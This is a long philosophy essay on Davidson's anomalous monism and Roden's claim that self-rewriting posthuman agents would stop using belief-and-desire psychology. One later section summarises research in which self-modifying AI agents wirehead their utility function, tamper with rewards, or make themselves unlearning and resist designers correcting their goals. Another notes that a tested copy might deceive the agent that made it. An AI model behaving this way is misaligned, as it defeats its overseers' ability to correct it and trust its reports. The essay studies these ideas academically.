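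Kim argues further that if the movement of Helen's finger already has a sufficient physical cause, her belief seems to have no causal role unless it is reducible to that cause. Berry (2014), in *Why is the causal exclusion argument a problem for anomalous monism?*, says this leaves physicalists to choose between reductionism and eliminativism. The argument is a problem for others besides Davidson, since Kim said, in a passage that opens *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, that it doesn't rely on strict laws or on the anomalism of the mental. Davidson can reply that the belief and the physical cause are one event, so they don't compete. Kim would then ask about the belief's content, and Davidson would again have to reply that Helen wouldn't have rung without that content.

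Even if Kim is right, it doesn't immediately follow that beliefs don't exist. When an explosion starts a fire, its loudness is real even though the loudness didn't start the fire. But people who talk about beliefs think they affect what we do, so beliefs whose contents made no difference to what we do would be very different from what people mean by the word.

### Geology and reduction without bridge laws

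Geology, like psychology, has no strict laws. Geologists can say that a river cuts its valley deeper over time, other things being equal, but an earthquake or a dam can always interfere. If a lack of strict laws were enough to make psychology irreducible, geology would be irreducible too, and few people would draw any deep conclusion about rivers from that.

Davidson agreed that most science is like this. His claim about psychology must be that we could in principle connect the geologist's descriptions exactly with physical ones, but could not do the same for descriptions of beliefs. That claim depends on his argument about rationality.

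The same observation makes Davidson's second claim harder to accept. We know that striking a match caused a flame without knowing any strict law about it, and it is hard to name a strict law that anyone knows. Davidson later argued that the idea of a physical change requires laws, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hedged laws would be enough. Without the second claim, he can't prove token identity, but psychology could still be irreducible because the argument from interpretation doesn't use that claim.

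John Bickle (1992) questioned whether reduction needs bridge laws. According to Roden, Bickle thought that no scientific theory can be expressed as a set of generalisations, and that psychology is therefore not peculiar in this respect. On accounts like his, scientists reduce an old theory by using the new one to build something that closely resembles it, and the new theory can correct the old one. If this is enough for reduction, the hedged links that Davidson allows might be enough to reduce psychology, and his argument would exclude only an unusually demanding kind of reduction.

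Davidson's defenders can accept much of this. An approximate reduction could work well for human brains, which are all built similarly, and still be of little use for understanding a mind built very differently. Roden assumes, without trying to refute Bickle, that Davidson is right or that his argument could be repaired, and asks what would follow for agents that can rebuild themselves.

### The space of reasons

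Wilfrid Sellars, whose story of Jones gave theory-theory its start, offers another reason to think psychology might be irreducible to physics. He held that we learn what exists from natural science, but that people also encounter themselves as thinkers who have to answer for what they say and do. In 1956 he wrote that when we call something knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describe it empirically. In that space, people justify what they say and ask others to do the same.

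Reduction is difficult because norms aren't regularities. If every child in a class writes that seven eights are 54, the regularity is that they write 54, but they ought to write 56. We could describe the movements of every pencil without saying that anyone had made a mistake. Likewise, a physicist could describe everything that led Helen to her conclusion without saying that a little blood is a poor reason to believe in a murder. Unlike Davidson's argument for token identity, this argument doesn't assume that every cause falls under a strict law.

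But it doesn't show by itself that there are no exact laws about when people have beliefs. In tennis, "out" is partly a normative word, since a player whose shot is out ought to lose the point. Nobody could work this out from the laws of motion. Yet the rules connect the word so exactly to where the ball lands that a camera can settle every case. Roden says that a result like Davidson's follows if the norms governing reasons can't be reduced to regularities in behaviour. To get that result, a follower of Sellars would also have to show that no exact line could be drawn between having a belief and lacking it. For that, he would probably need something like Davidson's argument that attributions of belief always stay open to revision.

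## The argument from successors that rewrite themselves

Even if Davidson is right, humans can manage with rough generalisations about mind and brain, because their brains keep the same basic design throughout their lives. In 2015 Roden argued that agents that could redesign themselves whenever they liked would have no use for talk of beliefs and desires.

### Possible successors

These agents are possible successors to human beings. Speculative posthumanism is the view that technology could one day produce powerful agents that descend from us but aren't human. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) counts artificial intelligences, minds copied into computers, and genetically altered people as descendants. Transhumanists think we ought to use technology to improve human abilities, but speculative posthumanists claim only that nonhuman successors are possible, and needn't think they would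 be a good thing.

Roden defines posthumans by their independence from a system rather than by their lack of a human essence, because he doubts that such an essence exists. The system, which he calls the Wide Human, consists of people together with their languages, cities, tools and domestic animals. A toothbrush belongs to it because it has no function outside it. According to his disconnection thesis, something becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave the system and act independently, and its descendants are posthuman too. Roden (2018) points out in *Disconnection at the Limit* that an abandoned phone has also lost its place in the system but doesn't count as posthuman, because it isn't an agent.

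The thesis leaves open what posthumans would be like. In one of its examples, people share their thoughts through such a rich non-verbal medium that they no longer need language. They might then lose the ability to have thoughts that a sentence could express, and so lose beliefs and desires. The agents in the 2015 paper may still have beliefs, but they can't use the concept of belief.

### The taste of milk

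Roden calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its physical or functional structure without losing its agency or its hyperplasticity. Its functional structure is what its parts do and how they work together, whatever they are made of. "Arbitrarily fine" means that however small a change the agent makes, it could have made a smaller one. "Any part" includes the parts it uses to remember, decide and carry out the changes. The agent can make these changes and remain able to make more, though a careless change could presumably destroy that ability.

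The idea came from Steve Omohundro's essay "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which speculates about the goals of generally intelligent robots. But a hyperplastic agent needn't be a robot. Its "brain" is whatever produces its thoughts and perceptions and controls its behaviour.

Suppose a hyperplastic agent has unpleasant memories that come back whenever it tastes milk. A person with the same problem might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy. The agent finds the groups of cells involved and changes the connections so that milk no longer triggers the memories. Roden says it could alter anything else it knows or values in the same way.

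This example makes the agent's position look better than the rest of the argument allows. The agent can be sure that certain cells will stay quiet when it tastes milk. But it may then enjoy milk, feel nothing about it, or wonder why it has always avoided it. He argues that the agent has no reliable way to answer questions about its own mind, including which of these reactions it will have.

### The steps of the argument

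The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every mental event is a physical event, but no laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.
2. Whatever a hyperplastic agent believes or wants, it could make some physical change after which it would no longer believe or want that.
3. Without such laws, the agent can't reliably work out from a planned physical change what it will believe or want afterwards.
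4. Rough generalisations from its earlier changes won't help, because they may not survive the next redesign.
5. The agent therefore can't use belief-and-desire psychology to plan its changes or to predict what it will think and do.
6. Other hyperplastic agents and human observers can't use it to predict or understand the agent either.
7. So belief-and-desire psychology would fall out of use among hyperplastic agents.

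The argument starts from anomalous monism, Roden's example of an anti-reductionist view. If each of the agent's beliefs is something physical, and the agent can alter anything physical about itself, then it can alter any of its beliefs.

The argument requires both that no exact laws link mind and body and that the agent keeps redesigning itself. A mechanic may know that turning a certain screw makes one model of engine idle faster. If someone rebuilds the engine from scratch, she can no longer rely on her rule, but an engineer can still work out from physics what the new screw does. A hyperplastic agent that wants to know what it will believe has only rules like the mechanic's, and it keeps rebuilding itself. Exact laws would let it predict its beliefs after any redesign, and if it never redesigned itself, it could manage without them, as people do.

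### Planning a change

Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent has, at any time, an "Agenda", a list of what its changes to itself should achieve. The list includes staying alive, keeping its hyperplasticity, and whatever else the agent cares about. Roden asks whether the agent could write this list in terms of beliefs, desires and values.

Suppose the agent writes "be more patient with strangers" and then considers changing ten thousand connections in its brain. It may be able to work out the physical effects, but there is no law from which it could then infer whether it will be more patient. Its records may show that it became more patient the last fifty times it weakened connections of this kind. A doctor with similar records would have good reason to expect the same result in the next person she treats, but the agent has rebuilt much of itself since those changes, so connections of this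 kind may now do something quite different.

Roden concludes that the Agenda can't be psychologically expressible. The agent could still write "be more patient", but it couldn't tell which changes would make it more patient, so the entry wouldn't help it choose between them. A useful Agenda would have to name states that the agent can reliably infer from its physical make-up, such as certain cells staying inactive when milk is present.

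### Keeping a belief

The same difficulty affects beliefs that the agent has no wish to change. Anna believes that Lima is the capital of Peru, and she can assume that she will go on believing it unless she finds evidence against it. She relies on assumptions like this whenever she plans, because planning has little point if her beliefs may change overnight for no reason. A stroke could make her forget it, but strokes are rare enough for her to ignore.

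A hyperplastic agent can't assume the same. Tomorrow it may rearrange its memory to save space and lose the belief about Lima without having found any evidence against it. Roden says there "could be no evidence" that a change the agent makes to itself would leave the belief intact. The agent also can't protect the belief by leaving the relevant part of its brain alone, because it would first have to know which part that is, and this is another question about how beliefs relate to physical states.

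Ordinary explanations of action have the same problem. They assume that a person's beliefs and desires last until she acts on them, as they usually do. If an agent might redesign itself at any moment, knowing what it wants now would be little help in predicting what it will do. Its promises would also be unreliable. It could promise to meet Ben at noon, but neither of them could know whether it would still care about keeping its word by then.

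### Other observers

Another hyperplastic agent would do no better. It could attribute the belief about Lima to its neighbour, but to predict anything from this it would have to assume that the neighbour will keep the belief. It probably knows even less than the neighbour does about what changes are coming.

Human observers couldn't interpret a hyperplastic agent either. Roden's brief explanation is that Davidson's radical interpreter relies on charity, which is itself a principle about beliefs and desires. The interpreter also needs evidence from different times, which makes the problem clearer. When a man says "Es regnet" on Monday and again on Thursday, she assumes that his words mean the same on both days and that most of his beliefs haven't changed. If he had rebuilt himself on Tuesday, the two remarks might be as unrelated as remarks by two strangers.

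Roden calls such agents "radically uninterpretable". He says that we couldn't understand them without abandoning the framework we use for one another, so we might still understand them in some other way.

In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) allowed that posthumans might be unintelligible in human terms, but in 2013 he denied that there were grounds for thinking them uninterpretable in principle. If there is no human essence, he argued, there is no fixed set of things that humans could never understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens, able to think both as we do and as they do. This is compatible with the 2015 argument if the go-betweens would have to learn to think about hyperplastic agents without using the concept of belief.

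### Useless to them

The conclusion is an instrumental elimination, and only among hyperplastic agents. It doesn't follow that they would have no beliefs. The argument depends on some psychological descriptions being true of them, since it is about how easily a change could make those descriptions false. Nor does it follow that people should stop talking about beliefs. Anna won't redesign her brain overnight, so Ben can still predict what she will do.

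Nozick's Martians could do without the concept of belief because they could calculate the motion of every particle. A hyperplastic agent might lack that ability, and would give up the concept because predictions based on it kept failing. Roden says that if these agents could plan their changes, they would have to understand themselves and each other in "an entirely different idiom". He says only that this idiom must deal with states they can infer from their physical constitution.

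Ironically, anti-reductionism leads to this conclusion even though philosophers often use it to defend the mental. When Paul Churchland complains that belief-and-desire psychology doesn't fit with neuroscience, a follower of Davidson can reply that it was never supposed to fit in that way. But the lack of fit is a serious problem for an agent that edits its own brain, because it needs to know how the changes will affect its mind. If the reductionists were right, a law might specify which arrangements of cells amount to believing that Lima is the capital of Peru. The agent could then check that a planned change would leave one of them in place. Anyone who wants belief-and-desire psychology to survive among such agents should therefore hope that it is reducible.

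In 2018 Roden assumed that our mental life depends on our physical state but cannot be reduced to it or inferred from it, and he called this assumption "modest". The claim about inference goes beyond Davidson, who thought that we can infer a good deal about people's minds from rough generalisations. The 2015 version is better because it gives a separate reason why rough generalisations would fail for a hyperplastic agent.

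### Bakker's argument from cues

The novelist R. Scott Bakker reached a similar conclusion in the same year without assuming that psychology is irreducible. Roden's post *Politics as Zombie Warfare* (2015) criticised an article in which Steve Fuller compared people who oppose life extension to zombies. Bakker made his argument in the discussion that followed, in a comment later reposted as *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth*.

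People can't see into one another's brains, so they rely on heuristics, quick rules that use a noticeable cue in place of information about what is going on inside. If Ben hesitates before saying he would be happy to help, Anna concludes that he would rather not. She doesn't know what process made him pause, but in people like Ben, hesitation usually goes with reluctance. People also use heuristics to judge their own minds. *From Scripture to Fantasy* (Bakker 2017) borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When people look back on a painful medical procedure, their rating of the total pain depends on how bad it was at its worst and at the end, not on how long it lasted.

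Bakker argues that we understand one another through heuristics, which work only against a stable background that their users take for granted. Transhumanists want to transform that background, so he concludes that their programme would make this understanding collapse. In the last stage, which he calls "hyperplasticity", following Roden, the connection between a cue and what lies behind it can vary endlessly, so the cue is useless. Simulation theorists should worry about this too, because Anna can't use her own mind as a model of Ben's if the two no longer work alike.

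Bakker's *Crash Space* (2017) describes a "crash space" as a situation in which our mental tools seem to fit a problem but don't solve it. He thinks anyone who has watched a person go through a psychotic episode knows what this is like. When people change their surroundings, they create crash spaces here and there, but when they change themselves, they alter their relation to everything at once. In *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism* (2015), he describes a related "Augmentation Paradox", in which improving one inherited ability degrades all the others that depend on its old form.

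Bakker even suggests that a widespread ability to wipe painful memories might destroy us. This is close to the milk example, but Roden considers only the agent that changes its memory, whereas Bakker's argument also concerns everyone who deals with that agent. Suppose Anna once lent money to her cousin, and the quarrel afterwards made her miserable. Ben is sure that she won't do it again. If she has wiped the memory, he will be wrong, and he may not be able to tell from her manner that anything has changed.

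Both arguments depend on the fact that rough rules about minds hold only while those minds keep much the same design. Bakker says more about why by explaining how people use such rules without knowing what makes them work. Both arguments also leave physical explanation intact, and Bakker thinks "causal cognition" is the only way forward.

But Bakker's argument doesn't depend on Davidson's. Even if every belief were reducible to a brain state, Anna would still have to rely on Ben's hesitation, and she would still misread him once he had changed. A reductionist can therefore accept Bakker's argument, but its conclusion is more limited than Roden's in one way, because it shows at most that our inherited abilities would fail. People who knew the right laws might still learn to read beliefs from a brain scan, a possibility that Roden's assumptions rule out.

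Bakker's argument also applies much sooner, because he expects every enhancement that reaches the market to be disruptive. Here he moves too quickly from the claim that people will change to the claim that they will stop understanding each other. People already learn to read friends whose moods or memories have changed through illness or medication. Understanding would collapse only if the changes came faster than people could learn new cues, or differed so much from person to person that there was nothing general to learn.

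One reader of *Crash Space* suggested that people would cope by telling new stories about themselves. Bakker replied that stories are about people acting for reasons, so whatever disables our understanding of reasons will disable stories too. He added that anything we build to help us cope will probably speed up the collapse. He may be right about stories, but he offers no evidence about how fast the changes would come. His argument also doesn't support calling the outcome "the death of meaning", because if the cues fail, Anna can no longer tell what Ben means, but Ben may still mean something.

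### An ideal limit

No one has ever encountered a hyperplastic agent. In 2018 Roden called hyperplasticity "an ideal limit" and conceded that even a significant degree of it may not be possible in worlds like ours. He compared the hyperplastic agent to the Shoggoths, shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. He called his use of the hyperplastic agent "salutary not demonstrative", intending it as a warning that our ideas about agents may not apply far beyond creatures like ourselves.

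The 2015 conclusion is conditional, so it could be true even if hyperplastic agents are impossible, but then it wouldn't apply to any future agent. Roden thinks the interesting question is how close to the limit an agent could come. An agent that rewrote most of itself but left its memory alone might still be able to rely on its belief about Lima. One that redesigned itself once a century could use ordinary psychology between redesigns. How useful talk of beliefs would be to real successors therefore depends on how much of themselves they change and how often, and the argument doesn't establish how much change would be too much.

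## Whether the argument from self-rewriting successors succeeds

How much an agent could change before talk of beliefs and desires became useless to it depends on how well it can tell what each change does to its mind. Roden thinks it has no reliable way to tell. Philosophers have hardly discussed this claim in print, and there seems to be no detailed published reply to his argument. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book *Posthuman Life* doesn't mention the hyperplastic agents he discusses there.

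Roden anticipated two of the objections below, that rough generalisations might be enough and that psychology might be reducible after all. The objections about copies, about the difference between having an ability and using it, and about agency don't come from any published critic, so only the reasoning given here supports them. Researchers have written about why a self-modifying machine would protect its goals, but they weren't discussing Roden, and using their work against him is also new.

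### Rough rules for a changing mind

People manage with the rough generalisations that Davidson allowed, but Roden at first seems to deny hyperplastic agents even those. He writes that no generalisations linking such an agent's present and future mental states would hold, because the agent could always defeat them by changing itself. But every rough generalisation has possible exceptions. The generalisation about pregnancy and smoking is still worth knowing, even though a blow to the head could make a woman forget that she is pregnant.

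Roden's better argument is that a hyperplastic agent is "protean", so a rule that it learned in one phase may fail in the next. This works against an agent that only looks up what similar changes did in the past, but the agent could also record how well its rules held up through earlier redesigns. A mechanic who has worked on forty models of engine knows which of her rules usually carry over to a new model, and how similar two models have to be before she can trust those rules. A hyperplastic agent might likewise learn that its rules about patience nearly always still hold when it alters less than a thousandth of its connections.

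These records wouldn't help if the next redesign were unlike any before it, and without laws, a small physical change isn't guaranteed to have a small effect on the mind. But the agent can manage without a guarantee. By definition it can make its changes as small as it likes, so it can stay close to designs it knows and stop when its rules begin to fail. Roden's argument works against an agent that keeps switching to unfamiliar designs, but it doesn't show that there "could be no evidence" about what a change will do.

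### Trying the change on a copy

An agent can also find out what a change does without predicting it. Software developers often run a new version of a program on a spare machine before they install it, and a hyperplastic agent could do something similar with itself:

1. It makes a copy of itself and changes only the copy.
2. It stops the copy from redesigning itself any further.
3. It questions the copy and watches what the copy does in many different situations.
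4. It works out what the copy believes and wants, as Davidson's radical interpreter would.
5. If it likes the result, it makes the same change to itself.

Suppose an agent wants to rewrite its memory to save space without forgetting that Lima is the capital of Peru. It tries the change on a copy of itself and asks the copy to book a flight to the Peruvian capital. If the copy books a flight to Lima, the change has probably preserved the belief. The agent has inferred the belief from the copy's behaviour, which is how Davidson thinks anyone finds out what anyone else believes. It hasn't used a psychophysical law, because it hasn't inferred the belief from a physical description.

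The agent must assume that after the change it will think as the copy does. Supervenience supports this, since the two will be physically alike. Davidson denied thoughts to a duplicate with no history of learning, but the copy didn't appear from nowhere, so it may have thoughts. Even if it doesn't, its behaviour shows how the agent would behave after the change, and the agent will still have its own history. Something with that history that books a flight to Lima when asked for a flight to the capital of Peru presumably believes that Lima is the capital.

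Roden's point that interpretation relies on charity doesn't rule out this test. It would do so only if talk of beliefs and desires were already useless for understanding the agent, which is what he is trying to show. An interpreter does need a subject that keeps roughly the same design for a while, but the copy does, because the agent has stopped it from redesigning itself.

The test is limited because it shows what the agent will think only until its next change, so every change needs a test. An agent that changes itself a thousand times a second can't talk to a copy each time, though it could save up a day's changes and test them together. The copy may also mislead the agent. It remembers planning the test, so if the change has altered its goals, it may give the answers the agent hopes to hear in order to get the agent to adopt the new goals. The agent could erase the copy's memory of the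 plan, but that would be a second change with unknown effects.

These difficulties make the copy harder to interpret, just as job applicants are when they know what the interviewer wants to hear. But employers still learn something from interviews, and a test that caught most unwelcome changes would greatly improve the agent's position, even if it missed some.

### Being able to forget

An agent's ability to delete its belief about Lima is no reason to expect that it will. Anna could burn her house down tonight, but Ben still expects to find it there tomorrow. Roden can reply that the danger is accidental loss, since the agent might lose the belief as a side effect of reorganising its memory. This argument is stronger, but it depends more on how many changes the agent makes than on its ability to make them.

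Suppose each unchecked change has a 2% chance of removing the belief about Lima, independently of the others. The belief then survives *n* changes with probability 0.98ⁿ. The 2% is invented to illustrate how quickly the risk builds up. Predicting an action usually takes more than one belief or desire, so the table also gives the chance that five of them all survive. In the last column, the agent tests its changes on a copy and catches nine out of ten losses, which reduces the risk to 0.2% per change.

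| Number of changes | One belief, 2% risk | Five attitudes, 2% risk each | One belief, 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 34 | 50% | 3% | 93% |
| 100 | 13% | Less than 0.01% | 82% |

An observer can still rely on the belief about Lima after five unchecked changes but not after a hundred, although the agent's ability to change itself is the same in both cases. An agent that had this ability but never used it could keep the belief as reliably as Anna does.

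The column for five attitudes favours Roden, because a single belief predicts little. But it may exaggerate the danger, because attitudes can be lost together. If a change that removes the belief about Lima tends to remove the beliefs about every other capital too, all five are more likely to survive than the table suggests.

The calculation also leaves out learning. An agent that has forgotten the capital of Peru can look it up in an atlas. If it has a 50% chance of relearning a lost belief before its next change, the chance that it has the belief at each change never falls below about 98%, however many changes it makes.

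An atlas helps only an agent that still wants accurate beliefs and can still read. It also doesn't record what the agent used to want. The agent could leave itself a note to be patient with strangers, but if it no longer cared about patience or its earlier wishes, it would have no reason to follow the note. The agent therefore has a special reason to protect its desires, or whatever it has in place of them.

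### Why an agent would protect its goals

In the 2008 essay that gave Roden the idea of hyperplastic agents, Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. His reasoning, as *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) summarises it, is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self pursues that goal too. For example, a chess player who wants to win next year's tournament has a reason to refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to winning. If Omohundro is right, a hyperplastic agent's goals might be its most stable feature.

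Everitt and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when this reasoning holds. At each step, the agent acts and then receives information from its surroundings. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, given everything that has happened so far. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the total, counting later scores for less than earlier ones. Along with each ordinary action, the agent chooses its policy or utility function for the next step. It can make essentially any such change at any time, so it resembles a hyperplastic agent in this respect.

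The model covers three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

| Agent | Standards it uses | How it expects its future self to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have later | By its present policy, though this makes no difference to the result | It adopts a utility function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | By its present policy, even if it has changed that policy | It is indifferent to changing itself and may damage itself by accident |
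| Realistic | Its present utility function | By whatever policy it will have then | It makes only changes that are harmless by its present standards |

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it would otherwise score 0.5 per step on average, and each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so playing on is worth 5. For a hedonistic agent, using the bug is worth 10, the highest total possible. A realistic agent can see that, after using the bug, its future self wouldn't care which moves it made and would probably lose. By its current utility function, using the bug is worth much less than 5, so it goes on playing chess.

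*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that a self-modifying agent won't choose to change its utility function. That proof assumes the agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly improves its prospects. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its own standards, every policy it later adopts will lead to equally good actions in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

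The proof can't refute Roden, because it assumes that the agent knows how its actions will modify it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say future work should relax the assumption. They do show that an agent able to foresee the results of its changes could be free to change almost anything about how it acts and still keep its goal.

An agent that can't foresee the results of changing itself still has a reason for caution. Suppose an untested change has a 2% chance of making the agent abandon its goal, which would guarantee failure, and otherwise makes success more likely. By the agent's present standards, the change is worth making only if it otherwise raises the chance of success by more than about 2% in relative terms, since 0.98 × 1.02 is slightly less than 1. An agent that reasoned like this would make fewer unchecked changes than one that tinkered freely.

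An agent that can rewrite itself might even use that ability to become less changeable. Some designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns more about what people value. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent of this kind may want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It would also resist its designers if they tried to correct its original goal. Self-modification could therefore leave an agent with more rigid goals than any human has.

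Agents that depend on partners have a further reason to limit how they change themselves. Nobody would lend money to an agent or share work with it if they couldn't rely on its promises. The agent would therefore do well to preserve whatever makes it keep its promises, or at least to announce changes in advance. Hyperplastic partners might do without trust. For example, they could build a device that hands over a payment at noon, whatever either of them wants by then. But such devices would help less with joint work, because partners can't settle every detail in advance.

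### Whether a utility function is a desire

Even if an agent keeps its utility function, it may not keep its desires. Everitt and colleagues call the agent's expectations about what it will observe its "belief", and the utility function combines with these expectations to produce action, much as a desire combines with beliefs. But they also show that, at least for agents that can't modify themselves, any policy is the best one for some utility function. That function can simply assign 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 whenever it doesn't. In this sense even Dennett's lectern has a utility function, which it satisfies perfectly by standing still, so wanting something must take more than having a utility function.

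A utility function that a program stores and consults is a better candidate, at least for a representationalist. But it may not match the desire we would attribute to the program. The chess agent's utility function scores the rewards it receives, which the designers only hoped would go with winning. Everitt and colleagues note that their proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to receive rewards without winning. If it did, we would probably say it didn't want to win at chess, even though its utility function had not changed.

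This helps Roden, who thinks a hyperplastic agent would have to plan in terms of states that it can infer from its physical make-up. A utility function at a known place in its code is such a state. The agent could check that the function was intact without asking itself what it wanted, so it might be able to preserve its goals using only the kind of non-psychological idiom that Roden predicts.

Outsiders, however, could still find talk of desires useful. Suppose a chess program rewrites most of itself after every move but always keeps the aim of winning and the ability to play well. Its opponent can't learn anything lasting about how it works, yet she can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. She takes Dennett's intentional stance, using the position on the board to work out what the program ought to believe, so she doesn't need to know what it believed before. Her prediction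 depends on the program keeping its aim and continuing to perceive and reason well, but it doesn't depend on any particular belief lasting.

The example is a serious problem for Roden's claim that belief-and-desire psychology would be useless to human observers of hyperplastic agents. But it doesn't show that they could use that psychology for everything people now use it for. The opponent couldn't predict the program's characteristic mistakes, and she could predict very little that depended on its private memories, such as whether it would remember a promise it made last week.

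In *Philosophical Posthumanism and Intentionality*, Piacente (2022) gives a different reason for keeping the intentional stance, without discussing Roden. Humanists think that reason and free choice make human beings exceptional. These require consciousness, and consciousness requires intentionality, because to be conscious is to be conscious of something. Piacente argues that posthumanists should challenge this view by following Dennett, not by denying intentionality altogether. They would then attribute intentionality to anything whose behaviour is easier to predict that way, and human beings would be only one case among many. He also thinks posthumanists should stop asking whether beliefs are real or a useful fiction, since what matters is that talking about them is useful.

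This does not weaken Roden's argument. If usefulness is the only reason to talk about beliefs, there is no reason to do so where it isn't useful, and Roden claims that it would stop being useful among hyperplastic agents. The chess program is a more direct objection, because its opponent can no longer follow its inner workings but can still use the intentional stance.

### Staying an agent

Roden's argument may also prove too much. A hyperplastic agent must choose changes that leave it an agent, so it has to be able to tell from a proposed physical change whether it will still be an agent afterwards. If being an agent means acting for reasons, this is no easier to infer from physics than whether it will believe that Lima is the capital of Peru. It might remain an agent by luck, but it couldn't choose changes because they would keep it one.

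Roden can avoid this result by defining agency without psychology. In 2018, he described a minimal agent as a system that maintains itself. Its "functional autonomy" depends on how well it can exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and a new skill increases it. An engineer wouldn't need to ask what a redesigned robot believed, or use the principle of charity, to calculate whether it would still find its charger. Agency in this sense is therefore different from belief.

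But there is probably no strict law of self-maintenance. Bacteria, robots and companies all keep themselves going, and no list of physical conditions seems likely to cover every way of doing it. The engineer succeeds because she works out what the robot will do and asks whether this will keep it running. The agent could use the same method for beliefs by calculating what its altered self would say and do, and interpreting the result. This would be the copy test with a simulation in place of the copy. Roden would have to explain why the method works for survival but not for belief.

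He could reply that attributions of belief are always open to revision, as Davidson argued, whereas a robot that runs out of power has plainly failed to maintain itself. The agent might therefore be less certain about its future beliefs than about its survival. But the attributions people make are open to revision too, and people still find them useful.

Roden also weakens his definition later in the same paper. He doubts that hyperplastic agents would maintain themselves in any sense familiar from biology, because nothing about them need stay the same except their hyperplasticity. If he is right, the engineer no longer knows what to calculate. Checking whether a robot will reach its charger is relevant only if staying charged counts as staying alive. He adds that we couldn't recognise such things as agents, which raises the question of whether they would be agents at all.

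### If psychology is reducible

If someone like Bickle showed that psychology is reducible, Roden's argument would lose its first premise. But not every reduction would help a hyperplastic agent plan its changes. If neuroscientists discovered which states of human brains are beliefs about Lima, their discovery would apply to brains built like ours, and might no longer apply to the agent after its next redesign. The agent would need laws that hold for every design it could adopt.

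Functionalists can offer laws of this kind, at least in principle, because they hold that a belief is any state with the right causal role, whatever it is made of. On this view, the agent could work out the functional structure of its next design and check whether any state in it would play the causal role of the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru. Many functionalists call themselves anti-reductionists because they deny that each kind of mental state is one kind of physical state, but Roden's argument does not work against them. It works only against those who think, as Davidson did, that reasons connect mental states in a way that no description of causal roles could capture.

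Even if psychology is reducible, the laws linking mental states to physical ones might not help in practice. An agent can't use a law that identifies a belief with some arrangement of billions of cells if it can't finish the calculation before it has to act. It would have to rely on rough rules and copies, just as it would if there were no such laws. Irreducibility therefore matters less than Roden supposes. It prevents an agent from calculating directly what a change will do to its mind, but the agent could be unable to do that calculation anyway, or could discover the effect in some other way.

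### How long an attribution stays good

A weaker thesis withstands these objections. Talk of beliefs and desires becomes less useful for predicting an agent as the agent makes more unchecked changes to itself, as each change puts more of its attitudes at risk, and as we try to predict further ahead. This thesis doesn't assume that psychology is irreducible, which brings it closer to Bakker's argument than to Roden's. It also allows that hyperplastic agents could go on using at least some of this talk if they changed slowly, tested copies of themselves or protected their goals.

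If the risk of losing a belief is 2% per change and the agent doesn't relearn what it loses, a single belief has about an even chance of lasting through 34 unchecked changes. An agent that changes once a month takes nearly three years to go through that many, so its neighbours could plan around its beliefs much as Ben plans around Anna's. An agent that changes once a minute takes about half an hour. Its neighbours could still ask it the way to the station, but they would be unwise to lend it money for a few days unless paying its debts was one of the goals it protected.

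## Whether an agent must be able to give reasons

Some philosophers think that an agent must be able to give reasons for what it does, as a borrower who doesn't repay a loan can be expected to tell the lender why. On their view, something that nobody could interpret in terms of reasons wouldn't be an agent. Roden accepts that if they are right, his hyperplastic agents are a contradiction in terms.

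When people say that someone has reasons for acting, they can mean that the person has produced a reason, was moved by one, or is answerable to reasons. Suppose Ben refuses to lend his cousin money and says that he can't afford it. He has produced a reason, because what he says counts in favour of refusing. He was moved by that reason only if it led him to refuse, and he may have refused because of an old grudge instead. He is answerable to reasons if he owes Anna a reply, or a change of mind, when she points out that he has just bought a car.

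Giving a reason, being moved by a reason and being answerable for an action can each occur without the others. A press officer can defend a minister's decision with excellent reasons that moved nobody to make it. A dog that runs to the door when it hears footsteps may be moved by a reason it can't give. A director who has forgotten why she approved a payment is still answerable for it.

### The dog at the door

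In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that a creature without language can't believe anything. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), sets out his main argument in three steps:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

If all three steps are correct, a creature without language has no desires or hopes either. Davidson defends the second step by arguing that to believe something is to hold it true, which he thinks nobody can do without grasping that it might be false. He defends the third by arguing that having the concept of belief involves attributing true and false beliefs to others, which requires a shared language for saying what they believe.

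Davidson also gives the example of a dog that, as we say, knows its master is home. If its master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle such questions, or even how to make sense of them.

Some questions of this kind have answers. If the dog barks at a man in fancy dress and calms down once it smells him, it apparently takes him to be its master. But nothing the dog does depends on whether he runs a bank. This suggests that "the president of the bank is home" is a bad description of what the dog believes, not that the dog believes nothing. Roskies adds that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only creatures with language have beliefs, because something else might have definite content too. Fodor's language of thought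 is one candidate, and an animal could have that without being able to speak.

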